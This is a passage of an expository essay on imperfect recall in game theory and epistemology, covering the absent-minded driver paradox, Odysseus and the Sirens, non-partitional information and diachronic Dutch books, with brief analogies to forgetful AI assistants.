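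If the bet is common knowledge, a weaker condition than nestedness is enough. An event E is self-evident to an agent if it can never occur without the agent knowing it, so that P(ω) lies inside E whenever ω does. Information is balanced if, for every self-evident event E, one can give each possibility set C a weight λ(C) so that:

Σ λ(C) = 1 for every state in E, and 0 for every other state

The sum runs over the possibility sets that contain the state. Information is positively balanced if the weights can all be zero or more. A partition is always positively balanced, because the cells inside E can have weight 1 and the others 0.

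In Example 2.1, when E is all three states, {a, b} must have weight 1 because it is the only set containing *a*, and {b, c} must have weight 1 because it is the only set containing *c*. State *b* is in both of these sets and in {b}, and the three weights must sum to 1, so {b} must have weight −1. The information is therefore balanced but not positively balanced.

These weights also account for the loss in Example 4.1. Multiply each payoff by the probability of its state and add up within each possibility set. The bet is then worth 1/7 in {a, b}, 1/7 in {b, c} and 3/7 in {b}, so it looks favorable everywhere. But the average over all three states is the weighted sum:

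1 × 1/7 + 1 × 1/7 − 1 × 3/7 = −1/7

The forgetful player counts its win in *b* three times, and the negative weight cancels two of these. If all the weights were zero or more, a bet that looked favorable in every possibility set could not have a negative average.

Theorem 4 generalizes this to any agent that is nondeluded, has positively balanced information and knows its own action, meaning that it would take the same action in every state it considers possible. Such an agent does at least as well as it would with any coarser partition. The forgetful player in Example 4.1 always bets, so it knows its own action, but its information isn't positively balanced. The player in Example 4.2 has positively balanced information, since the set of all three states is one of the possibility sets and can have weight 1, but it doesn't know its own action. In *b* it accepts the bet while considering *c*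 possible, and in *c* it would decline.

When all the players' actions are common knowledge, each player knows its own action, so Theorem 4 applies and positive balance rules out betting. In Theorem 5, Geanakoplos draws the more surprising conclusion that one could then give all the players identical information without changing what any of them does. Differences in information therefore no longer explain their behavior.

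An agent can satisfy positive balance without having nested information or knowing what it knows. The agent described earlier, which confuses whole numbers differing by at most one, is an example when the numbers run from 0 to 4. The only self-evident event is then the whole range, and the agent's possibility sets include {0, 1} and {2, 3, 4}. Giving these two sets weight 1 and the rest weight 0 satisfies the condition.

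For opinions, Theorem 6 requires only that information be nondeluded and balanced. Under those conditions, if the players' opinions are common knowledge, they are equal, as in Aumann's theorem. Negative weights don't invalidate the proof because it adds up equations instead of inequalities. If an agent gives an event probability *q* in every possibility set, the event still has probability *q* overall after those sets are added and subtracted. In Example 4.1, the forgetful player's action is common knowledge but its opinion is not, because it bets whether it expects to gain 1/5 or 1.

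An invented example of agreeing to disagree has three equally likely states, *a*, *b* and *c*. An agent considers {a, b} possible when the true state is *a* or *b*, and {b, c} possible when it is *c*. The agent always gives *b* a probability of 1/2, while someone with no information always gives it 1/3. Both opinions can be common knowledge without ever converging. The agent's information isn't balanced, because balance requires weights on the two sets that add up to 1 for every state. Since *a* and *c* each belong to only one set, both sets need weight 1, which gives *b* a total of 2.

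| Condition, in addition to nondelusion | What it rules out | Example 4.1 | Example 4.2 | Example 4.3 | Invented agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows what it knows, and nested | Betting in equilibrium | No | No | Yes | No |
| Positively balanced | Betting that is common knowledge | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Balanced | Agreeing to disagree | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The last four columns show whether each forgetful agent meets the condition. Geanakoplos proves that, given nondelusion, nested information is always positively balanced and an agent that knows what it knows always has balanced information. The good-news agent, like the player in Example 4.1, can therefore lose bets but cannot agree to disagree.

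### Ignorance of one's own ignorance

Samet (1990), in *Ignoring Ignorance and Agreeing to Disagree*, reached the result about opinions differently, by building each state out of propositions, including propositions about what each agent knows. He shows that Aumann's theorem holds if agents know only truths and know what they know, even if they don't always know what they don't know. The theorem still holds if agents "know" false propositions, as long as the prior gives zero probability to states in which they do and every agent always considers some state possible.

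He also gives a reason why an agent might know what it knows but not know what it doesn't know. Suppose an agent can handle only propositions up to some level of complexity. There are always more complex ones, which it doesn't know. To know that it doesn't know one of these, it would have to handle a proposition at least as complex, so it can't. Knowing that it knows something need not add any complexity. This seems to me the best defense of non-partitional information as a description of a limited agent, because it doesn't rely on wishful thinking or carelessness.

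According to Geanakoplos, Hyun Song Shin suggested that nondelusion and knowing that you know are the only properties we can expect of knowledge that an agent deduces from axioms. If so, such an agent will not agree to disagree but can still lose bets. *Non-Partitional Information on Dynamic State Spaces and the Possibility of Speculation* (Shin, 1989) extended the question of betting to a dynamic setting.

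The forgotten information can also concern the opponent's move. Brandenburger and colleagues describe a game of Matching Pennies in which the first player wins 1 if the two choices match and loses 1 if they don't. The choices match in two of the six possible states, with probability 1/5 each, and differ in the other four, with probability 3/20 each. The first player recognizes a winning state, but in a losing state it also considers one winning state possible and so puts its chance of winning at 4/7. The second player makes no such mistake and expects to gain 1/5. Both players therefore always expect to profit from a zero-sum game, although the first loses 1/5 on average.

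Errors can also help every player, in which case no opponent profits at the forgetful players' expense. In a three-player game that Brandenburger and colleagues take from Aumann, players who share a prior and make no errors each receive 1 in equilibrium. With errors, each can receive 3. Two of the players would normally be tempted to abandon the better outcome, each because of a different choice that the third player might make. Each underestimates the chance of that choice, so neither does.

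A later result appears not to require nested information. In *No speculation in rational expectations under generalized information*, Ishikawa, Matsuhisa and Hoshino (2002) show that there is no speculative trade if traders are nondeluded, know what they know, and each know their own expected utility after seeing the market price. Their example is a trader in emissions permits who notices normal temperatures but not unusual ones, and so has the same possibility sets as the forgetful player in Example 4.1.

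The result depends mostly on the extra assumption. The player in Example 4.1 doesn't know its own expected gain, because it expects to gain 1/5 in *a* but considers *b* possible, where it would expect to gain 1. In the permit example, each trader's utility depends on how many permits it holds and not on the temperature, so the traders have no reason to bet on the weather. Ishikawa and colleagues have shown that some agents without ordered memory are safe, but their result doesn't cover the agent that was losing money.

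### What the opponent needs

In Example 4.1, the forgetful player loses on average but wins three times in seven. After 100 independent rounds, it still has about a 6 per cent chance of being ahead. Example 4.2 is more dangerous because the forgetful player never wins. However, it loses only in *b*, so the opponent still cannot count on a profit from a single round.

The opponent also has to find the right odds. In a variant of Example 4.1 with the same probabilities, the forgetful player loses 1 in *a* and *c* but wins some other amount in *b*. Ignoring ε, it accepts the bet in every state if that amount is more than 2/3, and it loses on average if the amount is less than 4/3. An opponent who offered less than 2/3 would be refused in *a* and *c*, and one who offered more than 4/3 would lose money on average. To choose an amount in between, the opponent needs to know the probabilities and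 how the other player forgets, even if it knows nothing about the state. Geanakoplos proves that suitable bets exist, but not that anyone will find them. In Examples 4.1 and 4.2, there is also an equilibrium in which neither player ever bets.

Above all, the opponent needs the forgetful player not to learn from its results. In state *a* the player thinks it has a 3/5 chance of winning, but it loses every time. By its own estimate, the chance of losing ten times in a row in that state is about one in ten thousand. A player that kept a record of its bets would soon suspect that something was wrong. It might not work out which inference it had missed, but it could stop betting.

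This kind of learning also requires memory. When Samet extends his model to agents who exchange information over time, he adds an axiom that they never forget what they knew. A player that forgot its losing bets the way it forgets bad news would remember only its wins and have no reason to stop betting.

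## Odysseus and the absent-minded driver: plans that a later self does not follow

A forgetful agent can also lose without an opponent, by abandoning a plan that was right when the agent made it. Odysseus tries to abandon his plan because he forgets a fact about the world. In a more recent puzzle, a driver forgets only how far along the road he is, and economists and philosophers still disagree about whether that gives him a reason to change his plan.

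### Odysseus forgets the warning

The sorceress Circe warns Odysseus that his ship will pass the island of the Sirens, whose singing lures sailors onto the rocks. He orders his men to keep clear of the shore, puts wax in their ears, and has them tie him to the mast so that he can listen. When he hears the song, he struggles to get free and urges his men toward the island. They can't hear him and the ropes hold, so the ship sails past.

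Geanakoplos models the story as a tree with three steps:

1. Chance blows the ship toward the Sirens' island or toward a harmless island, which also has singing, though perhaps less good.
2. Odysseus knows from Circe which island it is. He either binds himself and uses the wax or leaves everyone free.
3. He hears singing and decides whether to stay clear or head for the shore. If he used the wax, he cannot give the order to go closer.

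Near the Sirens, the song makes Odysseus forget Circe's advice completely. If he still remembers it at the harmless island, where nothing makes him forget, his possibility set is {harmless} there and {harmless, Sirens} near the Sirens. The student who remembers passing an exam but forgets failing has possibility sets of the same form.

He can feel the ropes, of course. Since he binds himself only near the Sirens, they would tell him where he was if he asked how he came to be tied up, but he never asks. To allow for this, Geanakoplos lets an agent's action depend on what it is able to do as well as on its possibility set:

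if P(ω) = P(ω′) and A(ω) = A(ω′), then f(ω) = f(ω′)

Here A(ω) is the set of actions open to the agent at ω. Odysseus can therefore take the only action the ropes permit, even if he learns nothing from them.

At each point he picks the action with the highest expected payoff, giving each possibility a weight that reflects how often his own strategy leads there. Geanakoplos's Odysseus calculates that a beautiful song is worth a closer hearing 99.9 per cent of the time. Suppose that a closer hearing is worth 1, staying clear is worth 0 and a wreck costs 100 (these payoffs are invented). After forgetting the warning, he expects heading for the shore to be worth:

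0.999 × 1 − 0.001 × 100 = 0.899

Before Odysseus hears the song, he knows where he is and that he will later head for the shore if he can. If the ropes and wax lower his payoff by 5, he should use them near the Sirens to avoid losing 100, and leave everyone free at the harmless island. This is the only equilibrium in Geanakoplos's model.

With these payoffs, Odysseus averages 0.994 with the ropes. With a perfect memory he would average 0.999, because he could sail clear without them. Without ropes or memory he would average 0.899, the same as if Circe had never warned him. Forgetting can make her warning useless, but the warning never leaves him worse off.

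### Impatience or forgetting

In the 1950s, the economist R. H. Strotz explained such reversals by impatience. His Odysseus discounts the future heavily but treats the near and distant future almost alike. Suppose the song is worth 10, the wreck is worth −15, and he gives half weight to anything that is not immediate. From far away, both lie in the future, so sailing closer is worth 5 − 7.5 = −2.5. Once the song begins, it gets full weight and sailing closer is worth 10 − 7.5 = 2.5, so he changes his mind even though he has forgotten nothing.

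Geanakoplos has two objections. First, Odysseus makes sacrifices early for later rewards, as when he prepares the wax, so it is hard to believe that he would trade his life for a song just because the song came first. Second, he thinks clearly until the instant he hears the music, and a gradual change in how much he values the future could not produce such a sudden reversal. The second objection is weaker than it looks, because a discount that applies equally to everything that is not immediate, like the one in the example, also reverses his choice at the moment the song begins.

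A reminder would distinguish the two explanations. If a sailor shouted that these were the Sirens, a forgetful Odysseus would stop struggling, but an impatient one would keep struggling because he already knew that. The same test works on the email assistant that deletes messages without asking. If it stops when someone repeats the rule, the rule had probably dropped out of its memory.

Geanakoplos thinks many ordinary temptations involve forgetting. Some smokers and drug users know that a particular pleasure harms them, but when faced with it they forget this and reason from the general principle that pleasure is desirable. Others leave their money at home so that they can't buy fattening food, much as Odysseus had himself tied to the mast.

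### The absent-minded driver

Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, describe a man who sits in a bar late at night and plans his drive home. To get home, which is worth 4 to him, he must take the second exit off the highway. The first exit leads to a dangerous area and is worth 0. If he passes both exits, he can't turn back and has to spend the night at a motel, which is worth 1. The exits look alike, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed another. He knows all this in advance.

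The driver confuses two points on the same path, which Piccione and Rubinstein call absentmindedness. Geanakoplos's trees exclude this, because any two points that an agent confuses in them must lie on different branches.

If the driver has no way to randomize, he must do the same thing at both exits. Leaving gives him 0 and continuing gives him 1, so he plans to continue. Then he reaches an exit. On this plan he sees both exits on every trip, so he thinks he is equally likely to be at either one. Leaving now seems to be worth:

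½ × 0 + ½ × 4 = 2

That is twice what his plan will give him. But if he accepts this argument now, he would also have accepted it at the first exit and never reached the second. He must therefore be at the first exit, where he should continue.

The driver knew in the bar that he would reach an exit, and his preferences haven't changed. Piccione and Rubinstein find the example paradoxical because two principles of rationality conflict: he should keep to a good plan unless his information or preferences change, and he should choose whatever has the highest expected payoff given his present beliefs.

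### Leaving the choice to chance

The driver can do better by randomizing at each exit. If he continues with probability *p*, he gets home with probability p(1 − p) and reaches the motel with probability p². His average payoff is:

V(p) = 4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

The slope of this function is 4 − 6p, which is zero when *p* is 2/3, so his best plan is to continue with probability 2/3 at each exit. This plan is worth 4/3, and tossing a coin at each exit is worth 1.25. Randomizing helps because it sometimes makes him continue once and then leave, which no fixed plan can do. A lottery in the bar between "always continue" and "always leave" would not help, because neither plan is worth more than 1.

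Over nine typical trips with the best plan, he takes the first exit three times, gets home twice and reaches the motel four times. His payoffs add up to 12, an average of 4/3 per trip. He sees the first exit nine times and the second six times, so when he sees an exit, the probability that it is the first is 9/15, or 3/5.

Suppose he now reconsiders and believes that he can choose a new probability of continuing for both this exit and any later one. If he is at the first exit, the new rule is worth 4p − 3p². If he is at the second, it is worth 4 − 3p. Its expected value is:

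3/5 × (4p − 3p²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3p)

This is highest when *p* is 1/3. The new rule seems to be worth 1.8, compared with 1.6 for the rule he chose in the bar, so randomizing has not removed the conflict.

If he reasons like this, the only rule he will not want to change once he is on the road is to leave with probability 5/9. That rule gives him about 1.19 per trip, so he could keep his plans consistent in this way only by choosing a worse one.

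### Controlling one exit at a time

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, grant that the driver has different things to consider in the bar and on the road, but deny that there is a paradox. At an exit, he controls only what he does there. He knows he will reason the same way at the other exit, but changing his action at one does not change it at the other. He can coordinate the two actions only when he plans the trip in the bar.

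On this view, he should take it as given that he continues with probability 2/3 at the other exit. Leaving now is worth 4 if he is at the second exit and nothing if he is at the first:

2/5 × 4 = 8/5

If he continues at the first exit, he has a one in three chance of getting home and a two in three chance of the motel, which together are worth 2. If he continues at the second, he gets 1. Continuing now is therefore worth:

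3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5

Neither action is better for him, so he has no reason to depart from his plan. If his rule is to continue with probability *p*, continuing once is worth (4 − 6p)/(1 + p) more than leaving once. The numerator is the slope of V(p), so the two actions are equally good exactly where the slope is zero.

Piccione and Rubinstein had included this calculation in their original paper and proved that the best advance plan always passes the test when agents can randomize. In a second paper, *The Forgetful Passenger*, Aumann and colleagues repeated that the driver's optimal plan is still optimal when he acts.

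The converse does not hold, because an agent can pass the test with a poor plan. Suppose an assistant saves a file on Monday and by Wednesday has forgotten where. It could use either of two folders, but one is better. If on Monday it expects to look in the worse folder on Wednesday, it should save the file there. If on Wednesday it expects to have saved the file there, it should look there. Neither choice is wrong given the other, but the assistant would have done better to use the better folder on both days.

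### What remains in dispute

Everyone in this debate agrees that the driver does best over many trips by continuing with probability 2/3, but they disagree about what he should think when he reaches an exit. In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, their reply to the other economists, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) accept that he may control only his present action, but see no reason why he must view the problem that way. They question why he should treat a change of mind now as no evidence of what he will do later, when he will face the same situation with the same information.

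They also think the paradox is strongest when the driver cannot randomize, a case Aumann and colleagues considered less interesting. He must then plan either to always continue or to always leave, and neither plan holds up when he reconsiders one choice at a time. He should leave now if he expects to continue at the other exit, and continue now if he expects to leave there.

In *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, Gilboa (1997) attributes the paradox to how the problem is modelled. He argues that an information set should never contain two points on the same path, and treats the driver as two agents who do not control each other. Piccione and Rubinstein object that this approach removes the paradox by assumption. If both agents follow the same rule, each continues with probability 2/3. Gilboa's game also has an equilibrium in which one agent always leaves and the other always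 continues. Its expected payoff is 2 if each agent is equally likely to come first, but a single driver can't achieve it because he doesn't know which agent he is.

According to Piccione and Rubinstein, Halpern assumes that the driver reviews his plan only at the first exit, where the plan he made at the bar is still best. They reply that a driver who reviews his plan and decides to keep it could just as well be at the second exit.

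In another version, the driver can control his later choices. At each exit, a computer program calculates the best rule and then offers to replace itself with a program that continues with a different fixed probability from then on. If the offered probability is 1/3, a driver who assumes that he has refused any earlier offer expects 1.8 from accepting and 1.6 from refusing. But if he always accepts, he does so at the first exit, and his average payoff is only 1. An agent that can edit its own instruction file faces a similar temptation whenever it doesn't know how far through a task it is.

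A more recent proposal changes the recommended probability. Milano and Perea (2023), in *Rational updating at the crossroads*, distinguish the driver's possible destinations by time period and condition on the fact that he has reached an exit. The expected payoff is then:

2(4p − 3p²) / (1 + p)

This is highest when *p* is about 0.53. They claim that no other rule protects the driver from a series of bets that is certain to lose him money.

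The same figure came up in the comments on Wei Dai's forum post *The Absent-Minded Driver*. The commenter who derived it thought it suited a driver betting separately at every exit, but not one choosing how to drive, because it counts a trip past both exits twice even though the driver receives only one payoff. That objection seems right if the payoffs are per trip. Continuing with probability 0.53 earns the driver about 1.28 per trip on average, compared with 1.33 for the original plan.

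Milano and Perea also propose a model without any conflict. In it, the driver may be absent-minded at neither exit, at one of them or at both, and he always drives past an exit when he is absent-minded there. He should plan to leave at any exit he notices if:

4 × P(absent-minded only at the first exit) + P(absent-minded at both) > 1

When the driver notices an exit, he learns that he isn't absent-minded at both, but this never changes which plan is better. The model is useful for an agent that can estimate how often it misses things. However, Milano and Perea acknowledge that it reformulates the original problem, in which the driver always notices the exit but forgets that he has passed it.

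In *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver*, Board connects the puzzle with non-partitional information. In some of his variants, the driver's best advance plan is not optimal when each choice is evaluated separately, and a driver with more information can do worse than one with less. Aumann and colleagues' defense therefore does not apply to every kind of forgetful agent.

### Which remedies help

| Remedy | Odysseus | The driver |
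|---|---|---|
| Binding | Saves the ship, at the cost of the ropes | Binding himself to continue gives him 1 |
| Written note | Works if it says where he is and he reads it | A mark made at the first exit gives him 4 |
| Randomization | No gain | Raises his average from 1 to 4/3 |
| Rule chosen in advance | Works only if he still follows it after hearing the song | Works if he recalculates it at each exit and keeps to it |

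A note has to be explicit to help Odysseus. The ropes already work as a kind of note, but he would have to infer their meaning. A sign reading "these are the Sirens" would inform him even if he took everything at face value. He could write that sign before sailing, but the driver would have to write his note on the road, because nothing he writes in the bar can tell him which exit he has reached. An assistant may likewise need both a list of its rules and a log of what it has done.

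Piccione and Rubinstein assume that the driver has no notes, and their model does not show whether his trouble comes from his memory or from the road. Battigalli and Generoso's distinction between information received and information retained would settle this, because they count only the information received as part of the rules of a game. In a friendly game of chess without notes, players have to remember the earlier moves. In a tournament or on an online platform, the rules provide a log of every move, so a player with a poor memory can look them up. On this approach, absentmindedness is a limitation of the driver, and numbering the exits could remedy it without changing his memory.

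Odysseus gains nothing from randomizing because he makes each decision only once. Piccione and Rubinstein, following a result Isbell published in 1957, show that choosing at random at each decision can beat every fixed plan only if the agent is absent-minded.

An advance rule is more useful to the driver because he still knows the road, the payoffs and his own forgetfulness. Wei Dai suggests that he recalculate the best plan at each exit and carry it out, which doesn't require remembering anything from the bar. Odysseus can't recalculate his plan, because it depended on a fact he no longer knows. Similarly, an assistant that has lost a user's preference can't recover it by reasoning.

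An assistant might still keep a conclusion after losing the reasons for it. Piccione and Rubinstein give the example of an officer who can see the enemy and tell the artillery whether to fire, but can't describe the position to them. A person may likewise forget a detailed report but remember what he decided to do after reading it. The rule "ask before deleting" can protect an inbox even if the assistant has forgotten why the user wanted it, as long as the assistant doesn't drop rules whose reasons it can't recall.

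### Forgetting on purpose

Kuhn defined perfect recall by what the rules of a game allow players to remember, and Battigalli and Generoso object that it isn't clear how rules could prevent someone from remembering. Schlegel and Sun (2025), in *Conditional Recall*, suggest that software makes it possible to prevent an agent from remembering, and that the agent may sometimes want this.

They add an extra move to the rules, an imaginary pill that a player can take once to permanently forget chosen information. The player remembers taking the pill, and the other players see it happen. In practice, the pill could be a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that can prove to outsiders which program it is running. A language model working inside one could examine private information and then delete it.

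One of their examples, which they credit to Wei Dai, concerns a shopkeeper who sells to the same customer on two days. The product is worth the same amount to the customer on both days, and the shopkeeper knows only that this amount is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. If the shopkeeper remembers the first day, the equilibrium is as follows:

- On the first day, the price is 0.3, and the customer buys only if the product is worth at least 0.6 to him.
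- On the second day, the price is 0.6 if he bought on the first day and 0.3 if he didn't.

A customer who values the product at 0.5 refuses to pay 0.3 on the first day, because buying would reveal that he could afford more. The shopkeeper sells on both days with probability 0.4, and only on the second day with probability 0.3:

0.4 × (0.3 + 0.6) + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.45

If the shopkeeper forgets the customer overnight, the best price is 0.5 on both days. The customer then has no reason to hide how much he values the product, so he buys whenever it is worth at least 0.5 to him, and the shopkeeper earns 0.5 on average. A shopkeeper who remembers would earn just as much by promising to charge 0.5 on both days, if the customer believed him. Without such a promise, he will want to raise the price after a sale. The shopkeeper therefore does better when his later self knows less, whereas Odysseus has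 to restrain a later self that already knows too little.

Forgetting can also make it possible to sell information. A buyer wants to see the information before paying for it, but has no need to pay once he has seen it. The seller can safely show it to him if she can be sure that he will forget it if he declines to buy.

Sometimes forgetting helps only if several people do it together. Schlegel and Sun imagine a gang that kills any business owner who offers too little protection money, so that other owners will be afraid to do the same. A single owner gains nothing by forgetting the earlier killings, because the gang still has to maintain its reputation among the other owners. If all the owners forget together and the gang sees them do it, a killing would no longer influence what anyone offers, so the gang accepts low payments in the new equilibrium.

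These examples show what reliable forgetting could achieve, but Schlegel and Sun do not test a working system. They acknowledge that attackers have extracted information from trusted execution environments and that software could keep hidden copies. Ordinary truncation and compaction would not reassure the shopkeeper's customer either, because even if the record of the first sale is gone from the model's context window, the customer can't tell whether the developer has kept a copy.

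## Betting against someone who expects to forget

Most people forget things without planning to, and they usually know that they will. *Two principles of Bayesian epistemology* (Talbott, 1991) gives the example of a man eating spaghetti who knows that in a year he will have forgotten this dinner and will remember only that he eats spaghetti about one night in ten.

Suppose someone eats spaghetti tonight and expects to forget it within a year. A bookmaker offers him a ticket for $0.99 that pays $1 if he had spaghetti tonight (the prices are invented). He knows it will pay, so he buys it. A year later, the ticket is still unpaid and he has forgotten what he ate. He thinks there is a one in ten chance that it was spaghetti, so he sells the ticket back for $0.10. He has lost $0.89 regardless of what he ate, because he no longer holds the ticket. He found both prices acceptable at the time, so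 the two deals form a Dutch book.

The bookmaker doesn't need to know what the man ate. He can offer to sell a ticket for $0.99 or buy one for $0.01, and the man chooses. If dinner was fish, the man knows the ticket is worthless and sells one for $0.01. A year later he buys it back for $0.10, losing $0.09.

The diner's possibility sets during the meal are {spaghetti} and {something else}, so he knows which he is eating. A year later he considers both possible whatever he ate, like the assistant whose software deleted Monday's conversation regardless of its contents. He lacks perfect recall, but his information is partitional on both dates, so he is not making the mistake that lost Geanakoplos's forgetful players money on average.

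He must also forget the purchase. If he remembered paying $0.99 for the ticket, he could work out that he had eaten spaghetti, much as Odysseus could have learned from the ropes.

### Trusting a later self

In 1984 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a principle called Reflection, which tells people to trust the opinions they expect to have later. Let Cr₀(A) be a person's credence in A now, meaning the probability he gives it, and Cr₁(A) his credence at a later time. Reflection requires that:

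Cr₀(A | Cr₁(A) = r) = r

If he supposes that he will later give A a probability of *r*, he should give it *r* on that supposition now. His present credence should therefore equal the average of the credences he might have later, weighted by how likely he thinks each is. Hedden's *Time-Slice Rationality* describes a case where this is good advice. If you know that you will be optimistic about your health once you open the envelope with your blood test results, you should be optimistic already.

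Someone who expects to forget violates the Reflection principle. The man knows that in a year he will give a probability of 0.10 to having had spaghetti today, so under Reflection he should give it 0.10 now, while he is looking at the spaghetti. His later probability would be worth trusting if it were based on more evidence, but it will be based on less because he will have forgotten the meal.

Van Fraassen defended Reflection with a Dutch book. Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, sets out a general version, which works even if the man is unsure whether he will forget. Suppose he thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that he will. The bookmaker sells him the ticket for $0.99, with a refund if he still remembers the dinner in a year, and adds a side bet on whether he will forget:

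| | He forgets | He remembers |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket | Sells it back, −$0.89 | Refund, $0 |
| Side bet | +$0.178 | −$0.712 |
| Total | −$0.712 | −$0.712 |

The side bet is fair at his own odds, since 0.8 × 0.178 equals 0.2 × 0.712. It makes his loss the same in either case.

Van Fraassen concluded that rational people must obey Reflection. Rescorla (2016), in *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books*, notes that some philosophers instead found Reflection implausible and concluded that Dutch book arguments using bets made at different times must be flawed. Such a flaw would also undermine a well-known argument for conditionalization, the standard rule for learning from evidence, which says that a person who learns E should give H the probability they previously gave H on the supposition of E.

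### The road to Shangri-La

In a case that Frank Arntzenius published in 2003, a traveler loses confidence in something he remembers clearly. The guardians of Shangri-La toss a fair coin to choose his route. If it lands heads, he travels through the mountains and keeps his memories. If it lands tails, he travels by sea, and on arrival the guardians replace his memories of the voyage with memories of the mountains.

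The coin lands heads, so the traveler takes the mountain path, and on the way he is certain of his route. Nobody alters his memory when he arrives, but he would have the same memory if he had come by sea. Arntzenius concludes that his confidence that he came through the mountains should fall to one half. A bookmaker who charged him $0.99 during the journey for a ticket that pays $1 if he came through the mountains could then buy it back for $0.50.

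The traveler's possibility sets change in the same way as the diner's, so he has lost perfect recall even though his memory is genuine. An AI agent would be in a similar position if someone else could have rewritten its notes, because it could not rule out that an accurate note had been changed.

Conditionalization gives the traveler no reason to become less confident, because he learns nothing new on arrival. Hedden treats this as an objection to the rule. He also objects that, in cases of ordinary forgetting, the rule implies that a person should remain certain of what he ate for breakfast even when he can no longer remember it. A defender could say that the rule applies only to learning, not to losing evidence. Hedden replies that it would then be an incomplete account of how beliefs should change.

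Some philosophers reject the idea that a person's evidence depends only on his present state. Weatherson (2015), in *Memory, Belief and Time*, uses a variant of the Shangri-La case to argue that a person can sometimes retain a fact about the past as evidence without having to infer it from how things seem now. Hedden answers a related objection by arguing that the traveler no longer knows which way he came, because he could easily have had the same belief and been wrong.

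Schwarz (2025) argues in *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief* that people should retain beliefs their earlier evidence supported, even if their present evidence no longer does. Dropping such beliefs would predictably make people less accurate and expose them to simple Dutch books. It would also let them manipulate their evidence to become more confident of whatever they hoped was true. For example, a patient with a bad test result could arrange to forget it and then be justified in feeling hopeful.

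This advice could help the traveler who came through the mountains, since he still has the belief. It can't help the diner, who has lost both the belief and the evidence for it, or a traveler who came by sea, whose true belief the guardians have removed.

### One person or two

The best reason to think the diner's loss reveals an inconsistency is that he can foresee it without learning anything new. At dinner he could add up the two deals and see that he will lose $0.89. If he finds each deal acceptable but not the two together, his opinions seem inconsistent.

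David Christensen replied in 1991 that opinions held at different times don't have to be consistent. As Briggs reports his argument, believing something and later disbelieving it is no more inconsistent than two people disagreeing. On the night of the dinner, the bookmaker could sell the man a ticket for $0.99 and buy one for $0.10 from a friend who wasn't there. Together the two friends would lose $0.89, but neither would have made a mistake.

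Christensen also gave a counterexample to Reflection in which an imaginary drug makes people almost certain they can fly by flapping their arms. Someone who knows he is about to take it should not start believing now that he can fly.

Briggs thinks the comparison with two people goes too far. A person makes plans and draws conclusions over time, which requires his earlier and later selves to agree more than two strangers would. He may change his mind, but he shouldn't adopt a policy for changing it that makes no sense to him now. Briggs thinks that Reflection demands too much agreement between these selves and that Conditionalization demands the right amount.

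Briggs distinguishes incoherence from self-doubt. Someone who gives both rain and no rain a probability of 0.6 is incoherent. If he pays $0.60 for a $1 ticket on each, he loses $0.20 whether or not it rains. But the diner's opinions could all be true at once. If he forgot but never sold the ticket, he would gain $0.01 on the ticket and $0.178 on the side bet. He loses only because his later self, whom he correctly doubts at dinner, sells the ticket.

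Briggs therefore requires people to obey Reflection only if they are certain that they will conditionalize on true evidence. Everyone else should correct for the error they expect:

Cr₀(A | Cr₁(A) = r) = r − D

D is the amount by which the person expects the later credence to exceed what his evidence would support. It is negative if he expects to be too doubtful. The diner's D is 0.10 − 0.99 = −0.89, the same size as the bookmaker's profit on a ticket.

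This defends the man at dinner better than it defends him a year later, when he has failed to keep the credence that conditionalization prescribed. Briggs accepts that such failures can be unavoidable and does not blame people for expecting them.

### The time-slice view

Hedden rejects any requirement that a person's opinions fit together across time. On his time-slice view, what a person should believe at a given moment depends on their mental state at that moment, and their past and future opinions have no more authority over them than other people's.

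He argues for this with a thought experiment about a machine that scans a woman in New York, destroys her body and builds exact copies in Los Angeles and San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether either copy is the same person as the original. But we can work out what a copy should believe from her evidence alone. Conditionalization would require us to settle the question of identity first, because it ties a person's beliefs to that person's own earlier ones.

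Hedden compares a Dutch book over time to a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two people each make the choice that is better for them and both end up worse off. The diner fits this description closely. Suppose the bookmaker later pays $0.11 for a ticket on spaghetti, whether or not the man bought one at dinner. Each cell gives the combined result as the dinner self values it, then as the later self values it:

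| | Later self sells | Later self refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Dinner self buys | −$0.88, −$0.88 | +$0.01, −$0.89 |
| Dinner self refuses | −$0.89, +$0.01 | $0, $0 |

The dinner self gains a cent by buying, whatever the later self does. The later self expects to gain a cent by selling, whatever the dinner self did. Both would prefer that neither traded, but neither is choosing badly given what it knows.

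One objection is that prisoners may not care about each other, whereas a person's earlier and later selves usually have the same interests. Hedden answers that the two selves lose money because they disagree about which bets will pay, not because either is indifferent to the other.

A harder case for Hedden is his own example of Fickle Frank, a physicist who adopts a new interpretation of quantum mechanics several times a day without any new evidence. If rationality does not require Frank's opinions to be consistent with his earlier ones, it is not obvious what he is doing wrong. Hedden answers that any body of evidence supports exactly one rational set of opinions. Since Frank's evidence stays the same while his opinions change, most of them must be irrational. The diner's evidence, by contrast, has changed, so he is right to lower his credence to 0.10.

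This solution depends on a strong and disputed assumption, and Hedden offers only preliminary arguments for it. Without that assumption, he could say that people should not be disposed to abandon their opinions for no reason, but he admits that this requirement might sometimes allow dramatic changes like Frank's.

Hedden's view still allows people to learn from their former selves. If someone thinks that ten years ago he believed he was eating cereal, he should now believe that he was eating cereal then. Spohn (2023) similarly supplements Reflection with a backward-looking principle for forgetting and other unfavorable changes. Either approach would help the diner if he had a record of what he once believed.

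### Refusing the first ticket

Briggs reports that Isaac Levi and Maher (in *Diachronic Rationality*, 1992) replied that people would see such a Dutch book coming and refuse the first bet. Briggs finds Brian Skyrms's 1993 answer to them compelling.

Whether refusing helps the diner depends on what the bookmaker will offer later. If the bookmaker only buys back tickets he has sold, the diner can avoid the loss by declining to buy one at dinner. The diner then gives up a guaranteed gain of one cent because he can't trust himself to keep the ticket.

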